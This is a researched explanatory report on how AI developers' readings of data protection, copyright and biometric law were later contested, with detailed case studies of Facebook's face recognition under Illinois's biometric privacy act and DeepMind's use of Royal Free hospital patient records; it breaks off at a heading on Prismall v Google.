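# When AI developers' readings of the law were later rejected by regulators and courts

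## How a company decides that a practice is lawful, and who can later disagree

AI developers often act on a legal question before any court has answered it. For example, a developer may want to train a model on copyrighted books or on what people have posted online, and the statutes do not mention models. Usually nobody outside the company decides in advance whether the practice is lawful. The company goes ahead on its lawyers' advice, and a regulator or court takes up the question only if somebody complains, investigates or sues, sometimes years later. A company's reading of the law is the interpretation it acted on, or the one it defends in public or in court. A ruling is a decision by a regulator or court on whether the practice was lawful. Regulators and courts have rejected several well-known readings by AI developers and accepted others, and they have yet to rule on a few.

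### From legal advice to a launched product

A lawyer who has reviewed the statute, the regulators' guidance and earlier rulings usually estimates how strong the company's argument is, and seldom gives a plain yes. The lawyer might call the argument strong, or respectable but untested. American tax lawyers have a scale for these estimates, on which "more likely than not" means a better than even chance of winning, but privacy and copyright lawyers have no agreed scale. Executives then weigh the estimate against what the practice would earn, what a penalty would cost and what competitors are already doing. A company can therefore act on a reading that its own lawyers expected to be rejected, and later defend it with apparent confidence.

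European law deliberately gives companies the job of deciding whether their use of personal data is lawful. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national data protection authorities, confirmed in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that an organisation using personal data must identify its own legal ground for doing so. The Irish authority had requested the opinion in September 2024, telling the board that the national authorities had no harmonised position on AI models. The EDPB issued it on 17 December 2024, two years after ChatGPT went on the market. Anyone who trained a model on personal data before then had to interpret the law without a shared official position to check against.

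A drug maker, by contrast, may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, so sceptical reviewers examine the company's case before patients take the drug. Approval in advance delays good products along with bad ones. Enforcement afterwards lets every product out immediately, but relies on someone who has the right to object to notice a problem and act. Under European data protection law, nearly anyone can object. People whose data a company uses can complain to an authority or go to court, and the authority can also investigate on its own initiative. Under American copyright law, the rights holders have to sue. California's 2025 law on advanced AI models is the most restrictive of the three, since only the state's Attorney General can sue for its penalties.

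### Three bodies of law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since May 2018 and closely matched by a UK version, forbids any use of personal data that lacks a legal basis. *Process personal data lawfully*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), lists six: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, a task in the public interest, someone's vital interests, and the organisation's own legitimate interests. A company must pick one by the time it collects the data, according to Fazlioglu's *Refresher*. AI developers often pick legitimate interests, which doesn't require consent but has three conditions. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and the EDPB accepts that developing a chatbot can qualify. Second, the use must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive way would serve the same end. Third, people's rights and interests must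 not outweigh the company's. This depends largely on what people could reasonably expect, including whether they had made the data public, had any relationship with the company, or knew the data was online. Safeguards can tip the balance in the company's favour, but the EDPB does not count measures the GDPR already requires. Stronger protection applies to health data and to biometric data that identifies a person, such as a face template, which is a set of numbers computed from a photograph that lets software recognise the same face elsewhere. The GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless a listed exception applies, and the exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interests.

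The member states' governments want to change part of this. On 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would state explicitly that companies may use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Developers have argued this for years, so the amendment would write a disputed reading into the statute. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments' text would also allow AI training on sensitive data, under new safeguards. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament will probably not settle its position before February 2027, and the institutions will negotiate after that.

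American copyright law gives a developer less guidance. Its fair use doctrine permits some copying of protected works without permission. The statute, published on govinfo, names purposes such as criticism, teaching and research, and tells courts to consider four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use* explains. The first is the purpose of the use. Courts favour uses that are noncommercial or "transformative", which means that they add something new and do not substitute for the original. The second is the nature of the work, and courts protect a novel more strongly than a news item. The third is how much the user took, and the fourth is the harm to the work's present or future market. Courts have no formula for weighing these factors. Some have held that copying an entire work was fair, and others that a short extract was unfair because it took the heart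 of the work. A company that copies whole novels to train a commercial model can therefore identify most of the considerations on both sides but still cannot work out whether its use is fair. The Copyright Office does not give the public specific legal advice on fair use.

The newest rules require developers to follow safety plans that they write themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties, set out in *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA's archive of AI laws, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and which safeguards it will apply when a model has them. Each company sets its own thresholds,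 and it may rewrite its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Breaking the framework can cost up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act takes a similar but looser approach. Article 55, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of the most capable general-purpose models rely on codes of practice to demonstrate that they comply, and companies that sign the current code commit to adopting their own safety framework.

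### Judging oneself, on paper

A self-assessment is a company's own judgement, written or not, that it complies with a rule. Fair use does not require a written self-assessment, but the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) does when a planned use of data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation must then carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts. Large-scale use of health or biometric data and large-scale monitoring of public places always require one. The assessment must describe the planned use, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, estimate the risks to people and set out measures against them. The GDPR does not require the company to publish it. A company that relies on legitimate interests must also document the three steps of that test, according to a law firm's note, JD Supra's *GDPR*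 (2024).

The GDPR also includes a limited form of prior approval. A company must consult the regulator before it begins processing personal data if its impact assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. The regulator then has eight weeks, which it can extend by six, to give written advice, and it can use any of its powers, including a ban. The weakness is that this duty depends on the company's own assessment, so a company that underestimates the risk or overrates its safeguards never consults the regulator. For tasks in the public interest, including public health, national law can go further and require authorisation in advance.

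SB 53 has no equivalent of that consultation, and no official has to approve anything before a model is released. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases a model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

### How a dispute can end

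When somebody does object, the dispute can end in several ways, and some of them decide nothing about the law.

| Outcome | What it is | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's order | An instruction to change or stop a practice, or to delete data | Binds the company unless a court suspends or annuls it |
| Interim order | An emergency decision before the full examination | Binds for a time; the final decision can go the other way |
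| Fine | A penalty for a breach that the regulator has found | The company can appeal; payment does not make the practice lawful |
| Undertaking | The company's formal promise to a regulator to take certain steps | Not a ruling, though the regulator may publish its findings alongside; a broken promise invites an order |
| Court judgment | A court's decision on a claim | Binds the parties; in the US and the UK, a higher court's judgment also binds the courts below it |
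| Settlement | An agreement that ends a case, usually with a payment and no finding of fault | Binds the people it covers; leaves the legal question open |
| Annulment on appeal | A court cancels a regulator's decision, or a higher court overturns a judgment | The earlier ruling loses its force; the court's reasons show whether the company's reading won |

A regulator can combine several of these powers. The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* allows the regulator to set a deadline for compliance, ban a use of data temporarily or permanently, and order erasure. Imposing a fine does not affect the regulator's other powers, according to the GDPR's recitals (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). Fines for the gravest breaches, including those over the choice of legal basis, are capped at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fazlioglu wrote her chart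 after the Irish authority had fined Meta's Irish company nearly €400 million over its Facebook and Instagram services.

Annulments and settlements are easy to misread as rulings on whether a practice was lawful. A court may cancel a fine because the regulator lacked jurisdiction or broke its own procedure, without ruling on the practice itself. The company's reading of the law is then no better established than before. A large settlement reflects the risks both sides saw in a trial. In an American class action, where a few people sue on behalf of many, a judge has to approve the settlement, but the judge decides whether it is fair to the class members, not who was right about the law.

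A model can still be lawful to use even if a regulator or court finds that its developer processed the training data unlawfully. The December 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) distinguishes models that still contain personal data from anonymous ones. If personal data remains in the model, regulators judge case by case how far the original breach affects later use, and another company that deploys the model should check, among other things, whether a regulator or court has found an infringement in its development. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the original breach should not affect it. The EDPB's general guidelines on legitimate interests carry less weight than a ruling because they do not bind anyone, though according to JD Supra they are widely followed.

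### Finding out what the company believed

Outsiders can learn how a company read the law from its public statements, such as blog posts, privacy notices and letters to regulators, from its court filings, and from internal documents revealed by a lawsuit or an employee. A blog post written at launch shows what the company was willing to claim at the time, while a brief filed four years later shows the best argument its lawyers could find by then, which nobody may have thought of when the practice began. An impact assessment dated before the launch would often be the best evidence, but companies usually don't publish these assessments.

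The most direct evidence of how a company decided that a practice was lawful is its lawyers' advice, which privilege normally keeps secret. In American litigation, each side must hand over relevant documents, but a company's confidential communications with its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice are exempt. Europe has a similar protection, but in 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the chemicals company Akzo Nobel, that the protection does not cover communications with in-house lawyers in the Commission's competition investigations.

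Privilege matters partly because a company's belief that it acted lawfully often makes a legal difference. A US court can award up to $30,000 per infringed work in ordinary cases and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so a copyright defendant gains by showing that it honestly thought its copying was fair. But making that argument can give the other side access to the lawyers' files. In *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), a securities fraud case, a federal appeals court held that a defendant who testified to a good-faith belief that his conduct was lawful would expose his conversations with his lawyers to questioning. Companies therefore have a reason to argue about what the law means without revealing what they believed at the time.

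California's SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The clause that penalises failure to comply with the framework has no such exception. A developer that honestly misreads its framework may therefore be liable for breaching it but not for misleading the public. Outsiders would have trouble checking for either violation, because the law exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports to the state from public-records requests. But it protects employees with safety responsibilities who report a violation to the Attorney General, and they may be the most likely source of evidence about what a company knew.

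### Which disputes count

A dispute counts as a case here if a developer began a practice on some reading of the law, or of a rule it had written itself, and somebody later challenged that reading. It counts whether the reading failed, survived or is still awaiting a decision. This leaves out accidents such as data leaks, which no company defends as lawful. It also leaves out readings that nobody challenged and plans that a company dropped on its lawyers' advice. There is no public count of those, and they may be the large majority. The eight disputes chosen this way can show what happens to a reading once someone contests it, but not how often developers' legal judgements turn out to be wrong.

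## Facebook's face recognition and the Illinois biometric law

Facebook introduced a feature called Tag Suggestions in 2010 and brought it to the United States in June 2011. Users could already "tag" a friend in a photograph, which attached the friend's name and a link to their profile. The new feature guessed who was in the picture and suggested the name. Facebook turned it on by default, so people had to opt out if they didn't want it. A 2008 Illinois law required companies to get a person's written permission before collecting a scan of their face. When users sued, Facebook argued that the law did not apply to Tag Suggestions.

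### From an uploaded photo to a suggested name

In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, described the process in four steps. When someone uploaded a photo, the software detected and cropped any faces in it. It then centred each face, turned it to the front and scaled it to a standard size. Next, it computed a "face signature", a string of numbers that represents one particular image of a face. Finally, it compared the signature with the stored face templates of the uploader's friends who had face recognition enabled. If one matched, Facebook suggested that friend's name.

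Facebook used a user's photos to calculate a template, which marked the boundary between that user's face signatures and everybody else's. It stored the templates on its servers but deleted each signature within a fraction of a second. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Patel v. Facebook, Inc* (2019), Facebook made templates for users who had at least one tag, had not opted out and met some further criteria. Facebook estimated that it produced a signature for about 76% of the faces in uploaded photos, and that in 2014 it could match about 67% of the faces it detected to a user.

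### Written consent, or $1,000

The Illinois *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires a company to do two things before it collects a person's "biometric identifier". It must tell the person in writing that it is collecting the data, why and for how long, and it must obtain a "written release". The Illinois General Assembly reasoned that people can change a stolen social security number but not their bodies. The company must also publish a retention schedule, and destroy the data once the original purpose is satisfied or three years after the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

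The Illinois law lets "any person aggrieved by a violation" sue. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater, plus lawyers' fees. A company that unlawfully made face templates of millions of people could therefore owe billions of dollars. Plaintiffs later used the law against Clearview AI over its database of scraped faces.

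Three Illinois users, Nimesh Patel, Adam Pezen and Carlo Licata, sued Facebook under the state's biometric law in 2015, and their cases ended up before Judge James Donato in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Facebook first objected that its terms of use applied California law to disputes, and California had no such statute. The court refused to enforce that clause in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2016), because it would have left Illinois residents without the protection their legislature had given them. Facebook then had to argue about the Illinois statute itself.

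### Data derived from a photograph

The Act counts a "scan of hand or face geometry" as a biometric identifier, but excludes "writing samples, written signatures, photographs" and other items. It also regulates "biometric information", which is data based on an identifier and used to identify someone. That category excludes "information derived from items or procedures excluded under the definition of biometric identifiers".

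Facebook based its argument closely on this wording. Its software examined only photographs that users had uploaded. Photographs are excluded items, so Facebook argued that a template computed from them is information derived from an excluded item. On this view, a "scan" of face geometry means a scan of somebody who is physically present. The legislature's findings give this reading some support, since their examples are finger scanners at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Proskauer's *Facebook Files Motion to Dismiss Privacy Suit over Facial Recognition Technology* (2015) describes an identical argument by the photo storage service Shutterfly, and Courthouse News reported one by Google.

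Judge Donato rejected Facebook's reading of the Act in May 2016. The users alleged that Facebook's software mapped the geometric relationship of their facial features, and he held that this fell within the words "scan of hand or face geometry". He found nothing in the Act that limited scans to people who were present. The Act excludes photographs, but it lists them with handwriting samples, tattoo descriptions, height and hair colour, so he took the word to mean "paper prints of photographs" and not image files. He added that companies often scan biometric identifiers from an image. For example, an iris scan, which the Act expressly covers, is a high-resolution photograph of part of the eye.

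Reading "photographs" as paper prints is the weakest part of this answer, because digital cameras were already common in 2008 and the Act does not mention paper. The layout of the definitions supports a better reading. The clause about derived information limits only "biometric information", while a scan of face geometry is a "biometric identifier" no matter what the company scanned. However, this reading leaves the clause with little effect.

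Facebook raised the argument again before trial. In a second ruling, *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2018), Donato replied that he had already rejected it and three other federal rulings, two involving Shutterfly and one involving Google, had reached the same conclusion. No appeals court decided the point in Facebook's case. When Donato approved a settlement in 2021, he still listed the argument among the risks the users would have faced at trial, according to MediaPost's *Judge Approves Facebook's $650 Million Faceprint Deal*.

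Facebook also denied that its software scanned face geometry. Its expert, Matthew Turk, testified that the software analysed every pixel, learned on its own which patterns distinguished faces, and would compute a signature even from a picture of something other than a face. The users cited Facebook's research paper on DeepFace, a system that begins by locating six points at the eyes, nose and mouth. Donato held that a scan did not have to measure distances or angles, and left the dispute about the software to a jury.

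### Servers outside Illinois

Illinois courts presume that a state statute applies only within Illinois unless its text clearly provides otherwise. When the events in a case are spread over several states, the statute applies only if the essential ones occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Facebook had its headquarters in California and its American data centres in Oregon, California, Iowa, Texas, Virginia and North Carolina. The Act regulates the collection and storage of biometric data, and Facebook argued that it did both on servers outside Illinois. It also argued that the US Constitution barred Illinois from regulating commerce conducted in other states.

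Donato answered that Illinois residents had used Facebook in Illinois. If server location determined whether a state's law applied, a state without data centres could not protect its own residents online, and the consumer laws of states with data centres might apply nationwide. He also cited evidence that Facebook could switch features on or off for particular states "with apparent ease", so it could comply in Illinois without changing anything elsewhere.

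The Ninth Circuit was more cautious in 2019. The Act does not specify where a violation takes place, but the legislature had found that "major national corporations" chose Chicago and other places in Illinois as testing sites for biometric transactions. The judges inferred that it meant to cover people in Illinois even if some of the relevant activity happened elsewhere. They let the class action continue, but they were deciding only whether the users could sue as a group. For that, it was enough that the question of where a violation occurred had the same answer for all of them. If a violation occurred where the servers created the template, Donato could still consider whether the Act applied.

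### An injury without a loss

A plaintiff in a US federal court must have suffered a concrete injury. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a company's breach of a statutory procedure is not always enough, and gave an incorrect zip code as an example of a harmless error. Facebook argued that its users were in a similar position, since they had not lost a job or money, or even reported anxiety, and were complaining about a missing notice and consent form. An Illinois appeals court lent this argument some support in 2017. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a case about an amusement park that took a boy's thumbprint, it held that a merely technical violation did not make a person "aggrieved".

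Donato treated the lack of consent as the injury, because the Act lets people refuse, which they cannot do if nobody asks them. He distinguished earlier cases in which customers had knowingly put a finger on a locker's scanner or held their face to a camera for a video game. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court reversed the *Rosenbach* decision and held that a violation of the Act is enough to make someone "aggrieved", as the Act requires of anyone who sues.

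The Ninth Circuit agreed that the users had alleged a real injury. Once Facebook had a template of someone's face, it could identify that person in any of the hundreds of millions of photos uploaded each day. The judges thought someone could probably also use the template to identify the person in a street surveillance photo or to unlock their phone. They called the collection, use and storage of templates "the very substantive harm" that the Act targeted. According to Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Facebook's Article III Argument; Biometric Lawsuit Will Proceed* (2019), this put the Ninth Circuit at odds with another appeals court. The Supreme Court nevertheless declined to hear Facebook's appeal.

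### A mistaken reading as a defence

Facebook also argued that it owed no damages because, even if the Act covered photographs, it had reasonably understood the Act to exclude them. Donato called this a "very questionable mistake of law defense" because ignorance of the law does not normally excuse a violation. But he left open the possibility that a reasonable mistake could spare a company the $5,000 rate for intentional or reckless violations.

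The users disputed that Facebook had understood the law this way. They produced internal emails indicating that the company knew it was collecting what is "normally referred to as biometric data". Facebook offered contrary evidence, and no jury ever weighed the two. The emails are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company can know that its data is biometric in the everyday sense and still believe that the statute exempts it. But they do make it harder to argue that nobody at Facebook had reason to check the statute.

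### The price of settling

The two sides settled in 2020, before trial. Donato refused their first agreement, for $550 million, partly because it discounted the statutory damages too steeply and did not seem to require meaningful changes from Facebook. He approved a revised one for $650 million on 26 February 2021, in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021). Facebook also agreed to turn face recognition off by default worldwide for anyone who had not opted in, and to delete class members' templates unless they expressly consented.

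About 22% of the class submitted claims, compared with the usual 4 to 9% in consumer cases. JURIST's *Facebook settles landmark privacy class action suit for $650M* (2021) gave the number of people paid as 1.6 million, with each receiving at least $345. These figures imply a class of roughly seven million people, to whom Facebook might have owed $7 billion at the lower rate of damages. The settlement was about 9% of that amount. Because the case settled, no court found that Facebook had broken the Act.

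On 2 November 2021 Facebook's parent company, newly renamed Meta, announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion face templates. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook to shut down facial recognition system and delete data* (2021) reported that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (2021), Meta gave as one reason that regulators were "still in the process of providing a clear set of rules", though Illinois's biometric law was by then thirteen years old. JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021) reported that Meta kept the DeepFace software.

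Deleting the templates did not end the company's liability for having made them. Texas sued three months later under its own 2009 law, which requires a company to inform people and get their consent before it captures a biometric identifier for a commercial purpose. This law had no exclusion for photographs, so its text did not support Facebook's main argument in Illinois. The state also alleged that Meta had disclosed the data to others and failed to destroy it in a reasonable time, according to Hendrix (2024), in *Meta Settles Texas Biometric Data Lawsuit for $1.4 Billion*. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures $1.4 Billion Settlement with Meta* describes the case as the first under the Texas statute and asserts that Meta knew the law forbade what it did, but no court ruled on that claim either.

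### The man who never joined Facebook

Meta won the next Illinois dispute. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photos of him, and he sued because the software had computed signatures of his face. Donato ruled for Facebook in 2022, reasoning that it could not possibly obtain consent from every stranger in a photograph. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning in June 2024. The Act protects "a person's or a customer's" data, which the judges read as covering people who have no relationship with the company.

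The judges nonetheless upheld the result on a better argument from Meta. They reasoned that an "identifier" must be able to identify someone, so a scan that cannot do so falls outside the Act even if it is a scan of face geometry. A Facebook product manager had testified that nobody could reverse-engineer a signature and that non-users were anonymous to the company. Zellmer replied that signatures could predict age and gender, but those traits are not enough to identify a person, and the software had wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman. The judges distinguished him from the users in *Patel* because Facebook had made no template of him.

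In *Patel* (2019), the Ninth Circuit wrote that Facebook's software built a face signature from geometric data points such as the distance between the eyes, nose and ears. In *Zellmer* (2024), it wrote that signatures from the same software reveal nothing about a face's geometry. The difference comes largely from the stage each case had reached. In *Patel* the court was mostly working from the users' allegations, while in *Zellmer* it had sworn testimony that the plaintiff failed to rebut. A later plaintiff with a stronger expert could perhaps get a different answer. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, cautioned that the Ninth Circuit is not ordinarily the leading authority on an Illinois statute and that other courts might not follow it.

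Illinois amended the Act on 2 August 2024. Illinois courts had been treating each collection of the same person's data as a new violation, which exposed some businesses to billions of dollars in damages, according to Benesch's *Illinois Amends Biometric Information Privacy Act to Reign in Liquidated Damages* (2024). A person can now recover only once for repeated collection by the same method, and an electronic signature counts as a written release. A company that made face templates of seven million people without their consent could still owe $7 billion. The amendment left the Act's exclusion of photographs unchanged.

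## DeepMind and the Royal Free hospital records

In 2015 the Royal Free hospital gave patient records to DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind never disputed that the law protected the records. It and the hospital argued that the patients had consented, although nobody had asked them. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, rejected that argument in a ruling against the hospital alone.

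### The agreement and the app

In July 2015 doctors from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs the Royal Free, Barnet and Chase Farm hospitals, approached DeepMind about building software with the trust's patient data. On 29 September the trust signed an eight-page agreement with Google UK. The transfer of records began on 18 November, according to Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*. Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024), in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, a Court of Appeal judgment on a claim later brought on the patients' behalf, dated the transfer to October. The transferred records covered about 1.6 million identifiable people and five years of admissions, discharges and blood tests, including tests processed by the trust's laboratories for GPs. Some records contained free-text notes by hospital staff.

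DeepMind used the data for Streams, a phone app that warned doctors of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function linked to 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. In 2014 NHS England had told hospitals to adopt a standard algorithm that detects the condition by comparing a patient's blood level of creatinine, a waste product, with earlier results. But the alert often failed to reach the right doctor in time. Streams, which used no machine learning, ran the same algorithm and sent the alert to a doctor's phone along with the patient's history.

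The contract also allowed Google to build tools for detection, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". In October 2015 Google and DeepMind applied for ethical approval to predict patients' deterioration with machine learning. They received the approval but did not use it. When DeepMind announced Streams in February 2016, it did not mention how many records it held. *New Scientist* revealed the scale that April, and Google answered that it was using the data only for the kidney app.

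### Implied consent

Doctors in England owe their patients a duty of confidence, which comes from court decisions rather than a statute. They normally need a patient's explicit consent to pass identifiable records to anyone outside the patient's care, but they may assume consent within "direct care". For example, a surgeon can hand a patient's notes to a ward nurse without asking, because the patient expects it. Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, had set out the standard definition of direct care in a 2013 review. *Request for information* (Caldicott, 2016) quotes that definition, which covers the prevention, investigation and treatment of illness in "an identified individual", and also local audits that keep care safe.

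The hospital and DeepMind applied this rule to the whole project. They met Caldicott's panel in May 2016, and Caldicott (2016) summarised their position in *Your attendance at the National Data Guardian's Panel*. They held that the project was entirely direct care, so patients had consented implicitly. Stephen Powis, the trust's medical director, confirmed this in Royal Free London's *Request for information* (2016), a letter he prepared with DeepMind. He wrote that only clinicians would use Streams, while treating patients, and contrasted this with tools that analyse a whole population for research.

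There was a reasonable case for this reading. The algorithm needs a patient's past results, and a hospital cannot know in advance who will be admitted with failing kidneys. Powis argued that patients might come to avoidable harm if their history was missing when they arrived. NHS safety rules also required the hospital to test a new system on live data before doctors relied on it. In July 2016, a panel of unpaid independent reviewers recruited by DeepMind told Caldicott that the definition left "an unhelpful grey area". She replied that her latest review had given her no reason to revisit the definition.

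Powles and Hodson, a legal scholar and a journalist, thought the reading was untenable. The trust said that the condition affects more than one in six inpatients, so most people in the dataset would never need the app. Some had left the hospital for good or died. By the same logic, they wrote, DeepMind could hold the records of every NHS patient in case one of them needed Streams some day. This objection goes a little too far, since any hospital database holds the records of people who will never return, often on a contractor's servers. Streams differed from those databases because nobody was yet using it to treat anyone.

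### Testing an app is not treating a patient

Caldicott based her answer on that difference. In October 2016 she told the Information Commissioner that clinicians had only tested a prototype, so implied consent for direct care was the wrong legal basis (National Data Guardian, *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind*, 2016). In December she wrote to the trust that developing a technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it (National Data Guardian, *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind*, 2016). She also did not believe that the sharing matched what patients would reasonably expect, as implied consent requires. The trust told patients on its website that it shared data with outside organisations for their care, but did not name DeepMind.

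Powis (2016) objected that DeepMind had used no identifiable data to develop Streams, only to test it before launch. Evidence in the later court case supports him, since DeepMind designed the app with made-up data. But in February 2017 Caldicott accepted that safety testing was important and held that it was not direct care. She reasoned that doctors could not rely on an app under test, so any help it gave them was "limited and secondary to the purpose of the data transfer". She repeated this passage in a letter the following year.

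Her opinion was not binding, because her office had no statutory powers at the time. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, did have such powers, and the campaign group medConfidential had complained to her office in June 2016. Denham ruled on 3 July 2017 under the Data Protection Act 1998, which the GDPR replaced a year later. Lewis Silkin's *Could a timely PIA have helped save the Royal Free* (2017) lists her findings. The trust had not shown a legal basis for proceeding without patients' informed consent, and it had probably breached their confidence. Patients would not have expected DeepMind to use their records in this way, and could not object to a use they did not know about. The trust also had not shown that testing the app required 1.6 million people's records. According to medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017), the project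 had breached four of the Act's principles.

The finding about the number of records is the hardest to rebut. Powis had justified the full history by saying Streams would need it "once Streams is fully deployed", but Denham was asking what the tests needed. The trust ran three tests between December 2015 and May 2016, for about two weeks in total. Google later gave evidence that they had involved the data of 200 to 300 patients. The patients' lawyers disputed that figure, but the High Court accepted it, and the Court of Appeal did not need to settle the point. If the figure is right, the tests involved fewer than one in five thousand of the people whose records DeepMind held.

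The trust never applied under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which lets the authorities approve the use of confidential records without consent in specific circumstances. Powles and Hodson thought an application could have legitimised much of the project, though they doubted the section covered storing a whole trust's records to treat a few of its patients.

### An impact assessment that came too late

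Before the records moved, the project went through one outside check, the NHS's "information governance toolkit", a form on which an organisation assesses the security of its own computer systems. NHS Digital did not review DeepMind's answers until December 2015, after the transfer, when it approved the data centre. The form has no questions about whether a transfer is lawful or how many records it needs. According to Powles and Hodson, neither party approached the Information Commissioner, the medical devices regulator or the health research regulator about the transfer.

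The trust carried out a privacy impact assessment, an advance check of a project's risks to people, but began it on 8 October 2015, nine days after signing the agreement. Powles and Hodson found that the assessment did not cover the five years of historical records or the patients who would never have the relevant blood test. In her letter, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Denham criticised the trust for not completing an assessment before the project started. The 1998 Act, unlike the GDPR, did not require one, although her office recommended it.

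Lewis Silkin's lawyers argued that a timely assessment might have flagged many of the problems, and Caldicott's panel agreed. The second version, the trust's *Streams Project Privacy Impact Assessment* (2016), gives some reason to doubt this. The trust dated it 17 November 2016, months after Caldicott and the Information Commissioner had begun asking questions. Its sixteen questions do not cover the legal basis or what patients would expect. The trust wrote that the service involved no new arrangements for disclosing data, and that it would not make the data available to third parties. The second answer is correct only if DeepMind counts as the hospital's own contractor. An earlier assessment would not have helped much if the staff filling in the form already assumed that the project was direct care and did not have to justify that assumption.

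### A ruling against the hospital alone

Denham asked the trust to sign an undertaking. According to her office's press release, reprinted in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the DeepMind project and any future trials, and explain how it would respect its duty of confidence in future ones. It also had to complete a new impact assessment and commission an outside audit, which Denham could publish.

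The Information Commissioner did not fine the trust. The Data Protection Act 1998 allowed fines only for serious breaches likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Allen & Overy's *UK ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* noted that she also let the hospital keep using the data in Streams while it made the changes. By then the app had been in live use for about five months, but the ruling covered only the testing.

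The 1998 Act placed its duties on the "data controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and not on a "data processor" that handles data on the controller's instructions. Denham made no finding against DeepMind because she accepted that the hospital was the controller and DeepMind its processor. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind was a joint controller, since it had wide discretion over how to structure and analyse the records and the contract barely limited that discretion. Caldicott's panel had also noticed that parts of the contract read like an agreement between two controllers.

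DeepMind responded on the day of the ruling. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, pointed out that the findings concerned the hospital, but admitted that DeepMind had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules around patient data". They regretted not publicising the work in 2015 and said that the first contract could have been much more detailed. DeepMind and the trust had replaced that contract in November 2016. Suleyman and King did not say whether they now thought that testing fell outside direct care. Seven weeks before the ruling, King, DeepMind's clinical lead, had sent objections to the journal that published Powles and Hodson's article. Kun (2018), in *Editorial DeepMind*, described these objections as a formal complaint.

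### The audit disagrees

The trust hired the law firm Linklaters to carry out the audit. In May 2018 Linklaters concluded that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence, because testing Streams could count as an aspect of direct care. The Information Commissioner had rejected that reading ten months earlier. In the firm's view, a disclosure breaches confidence only if it would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. It relied mainly on *Source Informatics*, a Court of Appeal case decided around the end of 1999.

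Denham asked Caldicott for her opinion. Denham (2018) wrote in *Common law duty of confidentiality and the Royal Free* that she knew of no specific guidance telling hospitals how to protect confidentiality when introducing technology like Streams. The lack of guidance partly excuses the hospital's mistake. In her reply, Caldicott objected that *Source Informatics* concerned anonymised data and came before the Human Rights Act took effect, and that later courts had looked to the patient's reasonable expectations (National Data Guardian, 2018). She conceded that there was little case law on the limits of implied consent and that only a court could rule on them.

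Caldicott's argument was stronger. If the test is a clinician's conscience, a hospital can pass it by having good intentions, and nobody doubted the Royal Free's. The audit is also a legal opinion that the hospital paid for, and it did not overturn the ruling. Caldicott writes in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use* that the Information Commissioner closed the case in July 2019, reporting that the trust had done everything required of it and that no data protection concerns remained. The trust stopped using Streams for kidney alerts a few months later, and stopped using it altogether by the end of January 2023.

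### Prismall v Google

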